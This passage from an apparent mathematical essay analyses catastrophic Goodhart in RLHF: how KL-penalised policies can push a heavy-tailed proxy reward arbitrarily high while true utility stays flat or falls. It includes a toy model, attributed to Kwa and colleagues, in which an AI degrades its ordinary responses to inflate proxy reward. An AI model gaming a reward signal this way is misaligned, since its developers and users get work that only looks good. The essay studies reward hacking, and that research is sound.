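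Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, prove that with the divergence in this direction, KL(π0||π), the mean can rise without limit for any distribution that is unbounded above. In terms of policies, their construction multiplies the probability of every output with reward up to y by 1 − γ and gives the freed probability to outputs with reward above y. The log ratio of π0 to π is −log(1 − γ) for the outputs that lose probability and negative for those that gain it, so KL(π0||π) is at most −log(1 − γ) for every y. Setting γ = 1 − exp(−ε) keeps the divergence within the budget ε, and the average reward goes to infinity as y increases.

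Even a Gaussian reward is unlimited in this sense. With a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.01 nats, a policy can move about 1% of its probability to outputs with a reward above 1,000, which raises the average reward by about 10. In the direction that RLHF uses, the same policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about 5,000 nats. A developer who swapped the two arguments of the KL penalty would lose the protection that light tails provide.

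Agrawal and colleagues needed the lemma for the problem of finding the best of several slot machines, or arms, by sampling their payoffs. The samples come from the true payoff distribution, so the relevant divergence is an average over that distribution, not over the alternative. Suppose an algorithm must name the arm with the highest mean and may be wrong at most 5% of the time. By a known inequality, it must sample each inferior arm at least 2.1/KL times on average, where KL is the divergence from that arm's true distribution to any alternative that would make it the best arm. If an alternative is one millionth of a nat away, the algorithm needs at least about 2.1 million samples of that arm on average. If the algorithm has to work for all light-tailed distributions with unbounded payoffs, the lemma gives alternatives at arbitrarily small distances, so the expected number of samples is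 infinite.

Bahadur and Savage had proved a related impossibility result in 1956. No effective test can determine whether a distribution's mean is zero if all one knows is that the mean exists. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a known bound on a quantity such as the average squared payoff. Moving even 1% of the probability far enough out would violate that bound.

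## Why does true utility not rise with the proxy?

True utility stays near its base value for two reasons. If V is light-tailed, no policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can change the average of V much, regardless of how error and utility are related. The threshold policy, which raises the probability of the event U > t from q to p, changes this average even less than its KL divergence allows. It substantially changes the frequency of only a few outputs, and if error and utility are independent, the high scores of those outputs come almost entirely from error.

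### A small KL divergence allows only a small change in V

Applied to V and measured from the base average E_0[V], the Donsker–Varadhan inequality reads

E_π[V] − E_0[V] ≤ ( KL(π||π0) + log E_0[exp(λ(V − E_0[V]))] ) / λ

for every positive λ. To get an explicit rate, suppose V is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that the logarithm on the right is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. A Gaussian V with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. The right side is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ. The same argument applied to −V limits losses, so

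|E_π[V] − E_0[V]| ≤ σ √(2 KL(π||π0)).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses this bound to explain why the measured reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If V lies in an interval of length R, it is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, and the bound becomes R √(KL/2). For somewhat heavier tails, such as an exponential distribution's, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the divergence. If V is exponential with mean 1, the gain is at most √(2 KL) + KL.

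The table shows these bounds for the threshold policies when the error is Pareto with index 2 and p = t^(−0.8). The proxy gains exclude V, but adding a light-tailed V of ordinary size would barely change them.

| Threshold t | KL divergence in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Largest change in V if σ = 1 | Largest change if V lies between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0.11 | 5.0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
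| 10^4 | 6.3 × 10^(−3) | 12.6 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 10^6 | 2.5 × 10^(−4) | 31.7 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 10^8 | 8.4 × 10^(−6) | 79.6 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The last two columns hold for every policy with the given divergence, including one trained on V itself. If V is Gaussian, exponential tilting by V attains the bound exactly, so a developer with a perfect reward model and a budget of 6.3 × 10^(−3) nats could raise V by 0.11 standard deviations but no more. The small budget rules out a large improvement in V, even though the error in the proxy makes it look as if one has happened.

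The inequality allows larger changes in V at larger KL budgets. With 10 nats, V can move by up to 4.5 standard deviations in either direction. A policy can use almost all of the budget to raise or lower V and the small remainder to produce rare outputs with enormous errors. Its proxy reward can be arbitrarily high in either case, so a high proxy reward is no evidence of whether V rose or fell. V is guaranteed to return to its base value only as the KL divergence goes to zero.

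Kwa and colleagues prove this last statement in a few lines, without giving a rate. They use Lagrange multipliers to show that an exponential tilt achieves a given change in the average of V with the least divergence, and observe that the tilted average is finite when V is light-tailed. When the divergence is zero the two distributions are identical, so "by a continuity argument" the average must approach its base value. The proof does not establish this continuity, which is the difficult part. When V is heavy-tailed, zero divergence also means identical distributions, yet the average can be enormous at an arbitrarily small divergence. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality supplies the missing step because it bounds the average directly.

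### What the threshold policy does to V

The threshold policy keeps the base policy's proportions on each side of t, so its effect on V follows from the same subtraction as its effect on U:

change in V = (p − q) (E[V | U > t] − E[V | U ≤ t]).

Both conditional averages are the same as under the base policy. At t = 10^6, p is about 1.6 × 10^(−5), so for V to change by 1, the average true utility of outputs above the threshold would have to differ from that of those below it by about 63,000.

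If V is light-tailed, the outputs above the threshold cannot change its average much. A policy that gave only these outputs would have a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the base policy, so the sub-Gaussian bound keeps E[V | U > t] within σ √(2 log(1/q)) of E_0[V]. With q = 10^(−12), that is 7.4 standard deviations. Even if these outputs are all terrible, the threshold policy gives them too rarely to change average V by more than about 0.00012 standard deviations, roughly 190 times less than the 0.022 that its KL divergence allows. This calculation does not assume independence.

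If V lies between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by at most p − q, whatever the extreme outputs contain.

### How good are the outputs with extreme scores?

The quality of the extreme outputs matters more for policies that give them often, and for a V that is not light-tailed. Suppose V and X are independent under the base policy. An output with utility v exceeds the threshold if its error exceeds t − v, so compared with an output of utility 0, selection multiplies its weight by

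w(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, w(1) is about 15,000 at t = 10 and keeps growing with t. The selected outputs get better as t rises, because an output with slightly more utility needs less error to exceed t, and the smaller error is much more likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that E[V | U > t] goes to infinity if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero and V has a finite mean and no upper limit.

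For an exponential error of mean 1, w(1) is e, about 2.7, at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold doesn't change the average V of the selected outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out this case for V spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its formula gives an average V of 0.58 among the selected outputs, up from 0.5, for every threshold from 1 upwards.

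For a Pareto error of index 2, w(1) is 1.23 at t = 10 and 1.0002 at t = 10,000. The larger the threshold, the less an extra unit of utility helps an output to reach it. In general w(v) is (1 − v/t)^(−a), or about 1 + av/t when v is small compared with t, so for a light-tailed V

E[V | U > t] ≈ E_0[V] + a Var(V)/t.

With index 2, a variance of 1 and t = 10,000, the extreme outputs are 0.0002 better than average. The threshold policy with p = 6.3 × 10^(−4) then raises V by only about 1.3 × 10^(−7), but raises the proxy reward by 12.6.

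Selecting on the proxy can still help. In an example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the goal is again uniform, and the error has tail index 2.5 and a standard deviation only 1/256 of the goal's. As the threshold rises, the average goal among selected outputs first climbs, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its value without selection. In the declining phase, goal and measure are negatively correlated among the selected outputs. This is because an output with goal g passes the threshold m only if its error exceeds m − g, and it then overshoots by (m − g)/(a − 1) on average, which is the mean excess of a power law. A worse output needs a larger error to pass and overshoots by more on average, so among the outputs that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

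### The theorem on selection above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues prove that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E_0[V] as t grows under more general conditions. V must have a finite mean and be independent of the error X. X must be subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x about twice as often as a single error does, so a large sum almost always comes from one large error rather than two moderate ones. Power laws and lognormals are subexponential. V must also have a light enough upper tail compared with X that t^r P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some power r above 1.

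The proof first appeared in the LessWrong post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a function h(t) that goes to infinity slowly enough that P(X > t − h(t))/P(X > t) approaches 1, such as h(t) = √t for a Pareto error.

- When V is below −h(t), w(v) lies between 0 and 1, so selection only reduces the weight of these values. They contribute almost nothing to the average in any case, because V has a finite mean.
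- When V is between −h(t) and h(t), w(v) is close to 1 throughout, so selection leaves the distribution almost unchanged. This region eventually contains nearly all of V's probability.
- When V is between h(t) and t − h(t), the error must also exceed h(t), so the high score comes from two moderately large parts. The probability of this is small even compared with P(X > t)/t. Since V is below t here, the contribution to the conditional average vanishes.
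- When V is above t − h(t), utility alone nearly reaches the threshold. The condition on V's tail makes this so much rarer than a large error that its contribution vanishes even after multiplication by the size of V.

Only the region around zero remains, where V has the same distribution as without selection. A similar but easier split shows that the total weight, which is the denominator of the average, tends to 1.

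Kwa and colleagues also simulated selection by drawing N independent pairs of utility V and error X and keeping the pair with the highest sum, with N up to 65,536 and 100 trials for each setting. Except with the Lévy error, whose variance is infinite, they gave V a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in the proxy came from utility. With Gaussian errors, V kept rising with N. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student t errors, V rose at first and began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, where V had 10 degrees of freedom and X had 5, V peaked only near the largest N. With the Lévy error, V never rose noticeably above zero.

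The theorem does not cover one of the five declining cases, because V there followed a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose power-law tail is eventually heavier than the lognormal tail of the error. V should therefore rise again once N is large enough. But if the error is a rescaled standard lognormal, its tail stays heavier up to thresholds of several million, which 65,536 draws have no realistic chance of reaching. Which tail is heavier in the limit can therefore be irrelevant at the scores a developer sees.

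### When V has a power-law tail too

Suppose V and X are independent and both have pure Pareto tails, with index b for V and a for X. The sum exceeds a large t almost only when one of the two does so alone, so

P(U > t) ≈ t^(−a) + t^(−b).

When the error is responsible, V has its ordinary average. When V is responsible, its average is b t/(b − 1), by the same calculation as for the proxy reward. If b exceeds a, the share of selected outputs with a large V is about t^(a − b), and therefore

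E[V | U > t] ≈ E_0[V] + (b/(b − 1)) t^(1 + a − b).

The last term goes to zero only if b exceeds a + 1, which is the theorem's condition on tails in this case. If b lies between a and a + 1, the average utility of the selected outputs grows without limit, even though the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the same rate of growth for indices above 2. Their exponents describe densities, so they are one larger than the tail indices used here.

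When a = 2 and b = 2.5, about 1% of the outputs above the threshold t = 10,000 are there because V is large, and their average utility is almost 17,000. They raise the average utility of all outputs above the threshold to about 167. At t = 10^6, this overall average is about 1,670. The average proxy reward above the threshold grows faster, in proportion to t, so true utility makes up a shrinking share of it.

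The threshold policy multiplies this average by the small probability p = c/t, so its gain in V is about c (b/(b − 1)) t^(a − b), which goes to zero whenever b exceeds a. The result therefore holds for the threshold policy without the gap of 1 that the theorem requires.

| Index of V compared with that of X | E[V \| U > t] as t grows | Share of the proxy gain that is true utility, with p = c/t |
|---|---|---|
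| b above a + 1 | tends to E_0[V] | tends to 0 |
| b between a and a + 1 | grows like t^(1 + a − b) | tends to 0 |
| b equal to a, same scale | grows like t | tends to one half |
| b below a | grows like t | tends to 1 |

If p shrinks more slowly than 1/t, the proxy reward goes to infinity along a single sequence of policies, but p must still shrink fast enough for the gain in V to vanish. With p = t^(−s), the gain in V behaves like t^(1 − s + a − b), so it vanishes when s exceeds 1 − (b − a). Whenever b exceeds a, some s between 0 and 1 meets this condition and gives catastrophic Goodhart. For a = 2 and b = 2.5, s = 0.8 is enough, and the gain in V falls from 0.10 at t = 10^4 to 0.026 at t = 10^6 and 0.007 at t = 10^8. If b is only 2.1, the gain in V grows slowly with s = 0.8 but vanishes with s = 0.95, and the proxy gain still goes to infinity.

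In the case in the last row of the table, optimising the proxy works well because outputs with extreme proxy scores are mostly outputs with extreme true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between true utility and proxy score among these outputs tends to 1.

### A heavy-tailed V can go anywhere

If V is heavy-tailed, the threshold policy may leave mean V unchanged, but other policies with equally small KL divergences can raise it. One such policy applies the threshold to V instead of U. With b = 2.5, raising the probability of V > 10^6 from 10^(−15) to p = 1.6 × 10^(−5) gives a KL divergence of 3.6 × 10^(−4) nats and raises mean V by 26. With the same threshold and p, selecting on U raises mean V by 0.026. Higher thresholds on V can raise mean V without limit while the KL divergence stays small.

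A small KL divergence is also compatible with unlimited harm if V has a heavy lower tail. Suppose that tail also has index 2.5. A policy that makes outputs with V below −10^6 more frequent in the same way lowers average V by 26. It also lowers the proxy reward, since U = V + X, but mixing it in equal parts with the threshold policy for U at t = 10^6 offsets this. The mixture lowers average V by about 13, raises the proxy reward by about 3 and has a KL divergence of at most 3.1 × 10^(−4) nats. More extreme thresholds for both policies can send average V to minus infinity and the proxy reward to infinity while the divergence goes to zero. A KL penalty therefore permits worse outcomes than catastrophic Goodhart when V has a heavy lower tail.

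Whether true utility V is light-tailed depends on the task. If V is a person's satisfaction with an answer, measured on a fixed scale, it is bounded and so it is light-tailed. For an agent that trades shares, V is profit, and Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### When error and utility are dependent

If the error X and true utility V are independent, selecting for a high proxy reward U = X + V never gives lower expected true utility than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, the condition U > t becomes V > t − x, and keeping only the larger values of V cannot lower its average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds when averaged over x.

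If the error is not independent of true utility V, selecting for high proxy scores can lower V even when the error averages zero at every level of V. In the post's example, the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size grows quickly as V falls. The highest scores then belong to outputs with very low V and positive error. The construction works for any V with a finite mean and no lower limit.

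Dependence can also remove the benefit of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard Gaussian V with an error that is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost only from outputs with V in that interval, so V cannot rise without limit as it would under independence. They give the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0, but it is 1, because outputs with a higher V need a smaller error to reach t, and the Gaussian tail makes smaller errors so much more likely that V concentrates near 1 as t grows. They are still correct that an unbiased light-tailed error does not guarantee a large V.

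Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate what happens when goal and error are jointly Gaussian. In the notation used here, their result is

E[V | U > t] ≈ t (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

They assume that V has the larger variance, so the right side is always positive and V rises with the threshold. If X has the larger variance, a sufficiently negative covariance reverses the sign. For example, with variances of 1 for V and 4 for X and a covariance of −1.5, V falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the threshold rises.

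Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed a decline in true utility, but such a decline is not by itself evidence of a heavy-tailed error. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, and light-tailed errors independent of V should not reduce true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the error and V are dependent. Optimizing a policy for large errors may produce features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike.

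El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the error has a power-law tail and depends on the goal. The goal is never positive, and its negative is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail index falls from 4 when the goal is 0 towards 3 when the goal is very low. The worst outputs therefore have the heaviest error tails, and the average goal among selected outputs goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises. This decline is extremely slow, roughly following the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. At a threshold of a million times the typical error, the average goal is only about −3.5, compared with −1 without selection. At 10^100 times the typical error, it is about −15.

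Majka and El-Mhamdi obtain a much faster decline. Their goal is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. Given a goal of g, they draw a number Y from an exponential distribution with rate g that starts at 1, so a low goal tends to produce a large Y. The error is η Y^(1/a), where η sets its scale. Averaged over all goals, this error is Pareto with tail index a, which is one less than the exponent they call b. As the threshold m rises,

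E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^a.

With η = 1, the average goal falls from 1 to 0.0001 at m = 100 if the tail index is 2, and to 0.000001 if it is 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that the decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail. This does not contradict the idea that heavy tails are the danger, because (η/m)^a is also the probability that the error exceeds m, so a threshold of 100 is more selective when the tail is lighter. At thresholds that the same fraction of outputs exceeds, the average goal is about the same for every tail index.

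A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependence could arise in practice. A recommendation algorithm chooses content for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown them. The measure for comparing algorithms predicts the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds but underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the measure correlated with actual satisfaction at 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099, but the user's actual satisfaction was 986, compared with 56,539 under the best available version. The gap between the measure and actual satisfaction appeared to be heavy-tailed, and it arose from how each version changed the user.

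Even such dependence does limited damage if the policy has a small KL divergence and V has a light lower tail. In the worst case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, no policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy can lower the average goal by more than 0.15. In the example of Majka and El-Mhamdi, outputs above a high threshold have almost no value. The threshold policy produces them with probability p, so it lowers the average goal by at most p. At t = 10,000 and p = 6.3 × 10^(−4), the loss is less than 0.001, even though nearly every output responsible for the higher proxy reward is worthless.

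## Does the order in which the limits are taken matter?

The order matters. If the proxy reward has a maximum, the gain in proxy reward shrinks to zero as the KL budget does. If the budget stays fixed and the maximum rises, the gain goes to infinity. A low-KL policy can therefore earn a huge proxy reward only if the reward can go high enough for that KL budget. Under a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, other policies with large KL divergence score better than these low-KL policies.

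### A cap on the reward

Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The size required depends on the KL budget.

Let U_B be the proxy reward clipped at a cap B, so that every reward above B counts as B. Define G(ε, B) as the largest gain in average clipped reward that a KL budget of ε allows:

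G(ε, B) = the supremum of E_π[U_B] − E_0[U_B] over policies π with KL(π||π0) ≤ ε.

Suppose first that B stays fixed. If U is pure Pareto, the clipped reward lies between 1 and B, so the earlier bound for bounded variables gives G(ε, B) ≤ (B − 1)√(ε/2), which goes to zero as ε does.

Now suppose that ε stays fixed. For any target M, some policy within the budget raises the average unclipped reward by more than M. As B rises, that policy's clipped gain approaches its unclipped gain, so G(ε, B) eventually exceeds M. The two limits therefore do not commute:

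G(ε, B) → 0 as ε → 0, for every fixed B,

G(ε, B) → ∞ as B → ∞, for every fixed positive ε.

The table gives G for a Pareto reward of index 2.

| KL budget ε | B = 100 | B = 10,000 | B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 0.50 | 9.8 | 530 |
| 10^(−4) | 0.037 | 0.17 | 6.9 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.0035 | 0.0064 | 0.098 |

Without a cap, the highest average reward jumps from the base policy's average at ε = 0, where only the base policy is within the budget, to infinity at every positive ε. A light-tailed reward has no such jump, because its largest gain shrinks to zero as the budget does.

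### How high does the cap have to be?

We can find the cap B that allows a gain of M within a budget of ε by putting all the added probability on outputs at the cap. These outputs have probability q = B^(−a) under the base policy. Raising that probability to p adds about pB to the average reward, so p must be about M/B.

The earlier approximation for the divergence was KL ≈ p(log(p/q) − 1). Here log(p/q) is log(M/B) + a log B, so

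KL ≈ (M/B) ((a − 1) log B + log M − 1).

Setting this equal to ε gives the required cap. For index 2, a gain of 10 within a KL budget of 0.01 nats requires a cap of about 10,600. With a tenth of that budget, the cap must be about 131,000, slightly more than ten times as high because of the logarithm. The formula slightly understates the best policy's gain, since that policy also makes rewards just below the cap more frequent. At B = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, moving probability only to the cap gains 9.6, while the best policy gains 9.8.

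When ε shrinks while the cap B grows, the gain can approach any positive limit, depending on how fast B grows relative to ε. By the formula, B must grow like (a − 1)(M/ε) log(1/ε) to keep the gain at M. If B grows more slowly, for example as 1/ε, the gain goes to zero. The diagonal of the table shows this case, with gains of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.098. If B grows as 1/ε², the gain goes to infinity.

For a fixed budget, the growth of G follows from a result about risk models. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, derived the largest probability that any model within a given divergence of a heavy-tailed reference model can assign to values above B. For KL divergence and large B, their formula reduces to ε/(a log B). Multiplying by B gives

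G(ε, B) ≈ εB/(a log B).

This approximation becomes accurate very slowly. At ε = 0.01 and B = 10,000, it gives 5.4, little more than half the true value, because it omits the logarithm of ε.

G grows almost in proportion to B, so the choice of cap largely determines the answer. Doubling the cap from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the largest gain within 0.01 nats from 9.8 to about 17. Risk analysts had met the same difficulty. Kruse and colleagues report that earlier researchers truncated the reference model to make the worst-case loss finite, but object that the truncation level "always remains somewhat arbitrary".

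Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A bound rules out unlimited reward, but a high bound still allows a large gain that is almost entirely error. With a cap of one million, a policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy can gain 530 in reward.

A low cap may remove information that the developer wants to keep. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a share-trading agent's profits would leave it no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Clipping does less harm when extreme scores do not reflect real differences in value. In research on Atari games, for example, the usual reward is the change in score, clipped to between −1 and 1.

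### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without a cap, no optimal policy exists, and raising β does not help.

With a cap, the optimum exists for every positive β and is the exponentially tilted policy. To see where the tilted policy puts its probability, compare the outputs at the cap with ordinary outputs, whose rewards are far below β. Tilting leaves the total weight of the ordinary outputs close to 1. It multiplies the weight of the outputs at the cap by exp(B/β), from B^(−a) to B^(−a) exp(B/β). The two groups have roughly equal weight when

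B/β = a log B.

The optimum is mostly the base policy when B/β is well below a log B, but nearly every output is at the cap when B/β is well above a log B. The table shows the change for a = 2 and β = 100.

| Cap B | B/β | a log B | Share of outputs at the cap | Average clipped reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 13.8 | 2.1% | 28.5 | 0.24 |
| 1,457 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 46% | 771 | 6.9 |
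| 10,000 | 100 | 18.4 | 98% | 9,998 | 18.4 |

The switch is quite abrupt. Raising the cap from 1,200 to 1,800 increases the share of outputs at the cap from about 10% to about 84%.

With a cap, raising β does have an effect. When the cap B is 10,000, the switch happens at β ≈ 543. At β = 900, the optimum gains only 8.2 in clipped reward and has a KL divergence of 0.0083 nats, so it is a low-KL policy of the kind the theorem describes. For the optimum to remain such a policy as the cap rises, β must rise almost in proportion to the cap. If β = B/((a − s) log B) for some s between 0 and 1, tilting gives the outputs at the cap a probability of about B^(−s), so the gain goes to infinity and the divergence goes to zero as B grows.

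If β stays fixed while B rises, the optimum's average reward approaches the cap and its KL divergence grows like a log B, so both go to infinity. These optima therefore differ from the vanishing-KL policies, even though the same heavy tail makes both possible.

### Three routes to a high proxy reward

The next table compares three sequences of policies, each with a Pareto error of index 2. The first is the threshold construction with p = t^(−0.8). The second gives only outputs with rewards above t, so its KL divergence is log(1/q). The third is the capped optimum with β = 100 and B = t, whose gain is measured in clipped reward. The true utility V is sub-Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The proxy gains exclude V, and the last column allows any dependence between error and utility.

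| Policy | t or B | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence in nats | Change in V if error is independent | Largest possible change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold construction | 10^4 | 12.6 | 0.0063 | 10^(−7) | 0.004 |
| Threshold construction | 10^6 | 31.7 | 0.00025 | 3 × 10^(−11) | 0.0001 |
| Full selection above t | 10^4 | 20,000 | 18.4 | 0.0002 | 6.1 |
| Full selection above t | 10^6 | 2 million | 27.6 | 2 × 10^(−6) | 7.4 |
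| Capped optimum | 10^4 | 10,000 | 18.4 | 0.0002 | 6.1 |
| Capped optimum | 10^6 | 1 million | 27.6 | 2 × 10^(−6) | 7.4 |

At the same threshold, full selection has a much higher penalised score than the threshold construction. With β = 100 and t = 10,000, full selection gains 20,000 and the penalty subtracts about 1,800, leaving about 18,200. The threshold construction gains 12.6 and the penalty subtracts 0.6, leaving about 12.

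Policies with p between 0 and 1 do not do noticeably better than full selection either. The average reward rises by about 20,000 per unit increase in p. The KL penalty rises faster than this only when p is within about 10^(−79) of 1, so the best p is effectively 1.

The threshold construction can match a score of 18,200 only with a threshold of about 6 × 10^19. Its KL divergence is then about 8 × 10^(−15) nats, and a reward above the threshold occurs once in seven quadrillion outputs. This policy and full selection above 10,000 have equal scores, so the objective alone does not distinguish between them. Without a cap, some policies of both kinds score even higher.

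Kwa and colleagues say the low-KL policies are just one family of policies that achieve high reward. They think training is more likely to send reward and KL divergence to infinity together, which might let V rise. Zhang and colleagues ran training with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and a KL penalty. The proxy reward kept rising as the divergence grew, but scores from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed.

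A large KL divergence allows V to rise but does not make it rise. If error and utility are independent, V barely changes along either route to high KL. At B = 10,000, the capped optimum has a KL divergence of 18.4 nats but raises V by only 0.0002 standard deviations, whereas a policy optimized for V at the same divergence could raise it by about 6 standard deviations.

V can change substantially along these high-KL routes only if the outputs with the largest errors are unusually good or unusually bad. Kwa and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) as a reason to expect bad ones. When goals compete for limited resources, pushing a proxy to extremes can reduce true utility.

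In the high-KL rows of the table, the KL divergence no longer guarantees that V stays near its base value.

### When would a low KL divergence be favoured?

Kwa and colleagues describe two objectives under which they expect V to stay near its base value. In the first, the developer applies a bounded function σ, such as a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1, to the average proxy reward. The objective is then

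σ(E[U]) − β KL(π||π0).

They print a plus sign before the KL term, but their argument requires a minus sign, since a plus would reward divergence.

With this correction, the argument holds. A heavy-tailed reward allows σ(E[U]) to be arbitrarily close to 1 at an arbitrarily small divergence, so the best possible score is 1. Any policy that scores within δ of 1 must have a KL divergence of at most δ/β, because σ(E[U]) cannot exceed 1. If β = 0.1, for example, a policy within 0.001 of the best score is at most 0.01 nats from the base policy, and a sub-Gaussian V can change by at most 0.14 standard deviations. The policy's average proxy reward must still be at least 6.9, since the sigmoid is below 0.999 for anything lower. Further increases in reward barely raise the score, but reducing the divergence still improves it.

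This objective is unusual, however. Standard RLHF averages the rewards of individual outputs, so a developer who wants to bound the reward would more naturally apply the sigmoid to each output's reward rather than to the average, and maximise E[σ(U)]. This caps each output's reward at 1. A policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy can then raise the average by at most 0.07, and an optimal policy exists for every β.

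The second objective keeps the KL divergence at a fixed target, as a controller does when it adjusts β during training. Kwa and colleagues point out that the target puts a finite limit on V, and they think V will probably stay close to its base value. They support this with a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it produces outputs with extreme errors, and how large those errors are. To increase the proxy reward at the same divergence, the AI makes the errors larger and either produces them less often or lowers the quality of its ordinary responses. They argue that once the average reward is large, lowering quality raises the proxy reward more than producing the errors less often does.

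A calculation supports them when V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the error. Raising V by v for the ordinary outputs takes v²/2 nats, so at that point a further nat would raise V by 1/v. A further nat spent on outputs at the cap adds about B/log(p/q) to the proxy reward. The optimum balances the two, which gives

v ≈ log(p/q)/B.

With a target of 0.01 nats and a cap of 10,000, v is only about 0.0011. Using all 0.01 nats to increase V would have raised it by 0.14.

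The KL divergence does not go to zero in this case, so the result depends partly on how good the outputs at the cap are. With a target of 0.01 nats, these outputs make up about 0.1% of the total and can change V by at most 0.006 standard deviations, even if error and utility are dependent. With a target of 10 nats and the same cap, they make up 58%, and V could rise or fall by as much as 3.5 standard deviations if error and utility are dependent.

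Raising the cap B shrinks the possible change in average V only slowly. The share of outputs at the cap falls roughly as ε/(a log B), while their average V can differ from the base average by at most √(2a log B) standard deviations. Their product bounds the overall change and goes to zero as B grows, so average V returns to its base value whatever the dependence between V and the error, as Kwa and colleagues expect. But with a target of 10 nats and a cap of one million, the share is still 39% and average V could change by 2.9 standard deviations. Getting that below 0.1 would take a cap of around e^10,000.

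## What changes with the tail index of the error?

A KL budget does not limit the proxy reward at any finite tail index, but the index determines whether the base policy's average reward is finite, how rare the outputs that a low-KL policy relies on are, and which stricter divergences would limit the reward. The calculations below assume U is pure Pareto with a minimum of 1 and leave out V unless noted.

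### An index of 1 or less

If a is at most 1, the base policy already has infinite expected proxy reward, at a KL divergence of zero. Deo covers the corresponding case for financial losses in a footnote, since the reference model then already has an infinite mean. The gain over the base policy is undefined, because it would be infinity minus infinity. The penalised objective is also useless for comparing policies. For any β, it is infinite both for the base policy and for a policy that halves the probability of every output with a reward above 1,000.

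Kwa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a finite mean, and their construction needs that assumption. The construction is meant to increase the probability that U > t by setting it to c/t. But with a = 0.5 and t = 10,000, U already exceeds t in 1% of the base policy's outputs, so choosing c = 10 would reduce that to 0.1%.

A reward cap B restores a finite average. For a pure Pareto reward, the average clipped reward is 1 plus the integral of t^(−a) from 1 to B:

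E_0[min(U, B)] = (B^(1−a) − a)/(1 − a), or 1 + log B if a = 1.

At a = 0.5, the average with a cap of B is 2√B − 1, which is 199 for a cap of 10,000 and about 20,000 for a cap of 100 million. At a = 1, the same caps give only 10.2 and 19.4. When a exceeds 1, the average approaches a finite limit as the cap rises. At a = 1.5, it is 2.98 with a cap of 10,000 and never exceeds 3.

With a cap, gains are well defined, but KL still limits them poorly. For a tail index of a = 0.5, a cap of 10,000 and a budget of 0.01 nats, a policy can raise the share of outputs at the cap from 1% to 2.7%, which adds about 169 to the average of 199. With a cap of 100 million, the same budget can raise the share from 0.01% to 0.38%, which adds about 366,000 to an average of 20,000. The possible gain therefore grows faster than the original average as the cap rises.

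At an index of exactly 1, a slowly varying factor can still make the mean finite. One example is the distribution with

P(U > t) = e/(t (log t)²) for t at least e.

An error with tail probability e/(t (log t)²) for t ≥ e has tail index 1 and a finite mean of 2e, or about 5.4, so the theorem applies. The average reward above a threshold t is t(1 + log t), which is no longer a fixed multiple of t. If the policy puts probability p = 1/t above the threshold, the gain is 9.9 at t = 10^4, with a KL divergence of 2.5 × 10^(−4) nats, and 19.3 at t = 10^8, with a KL divergence of 3.8 × 10^(−8) nats. For an index a above 1, choosing p = c/t gives a gain that levels off at c a/(a − 1). Here the gain keeps growing like log t, as expected, since a/(a − 1) is infinite at a = 1. A tail of the form 1/(t log t), with only one logarithm, would still have an infinite mean.

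### Finite mean, finite variance and beyond

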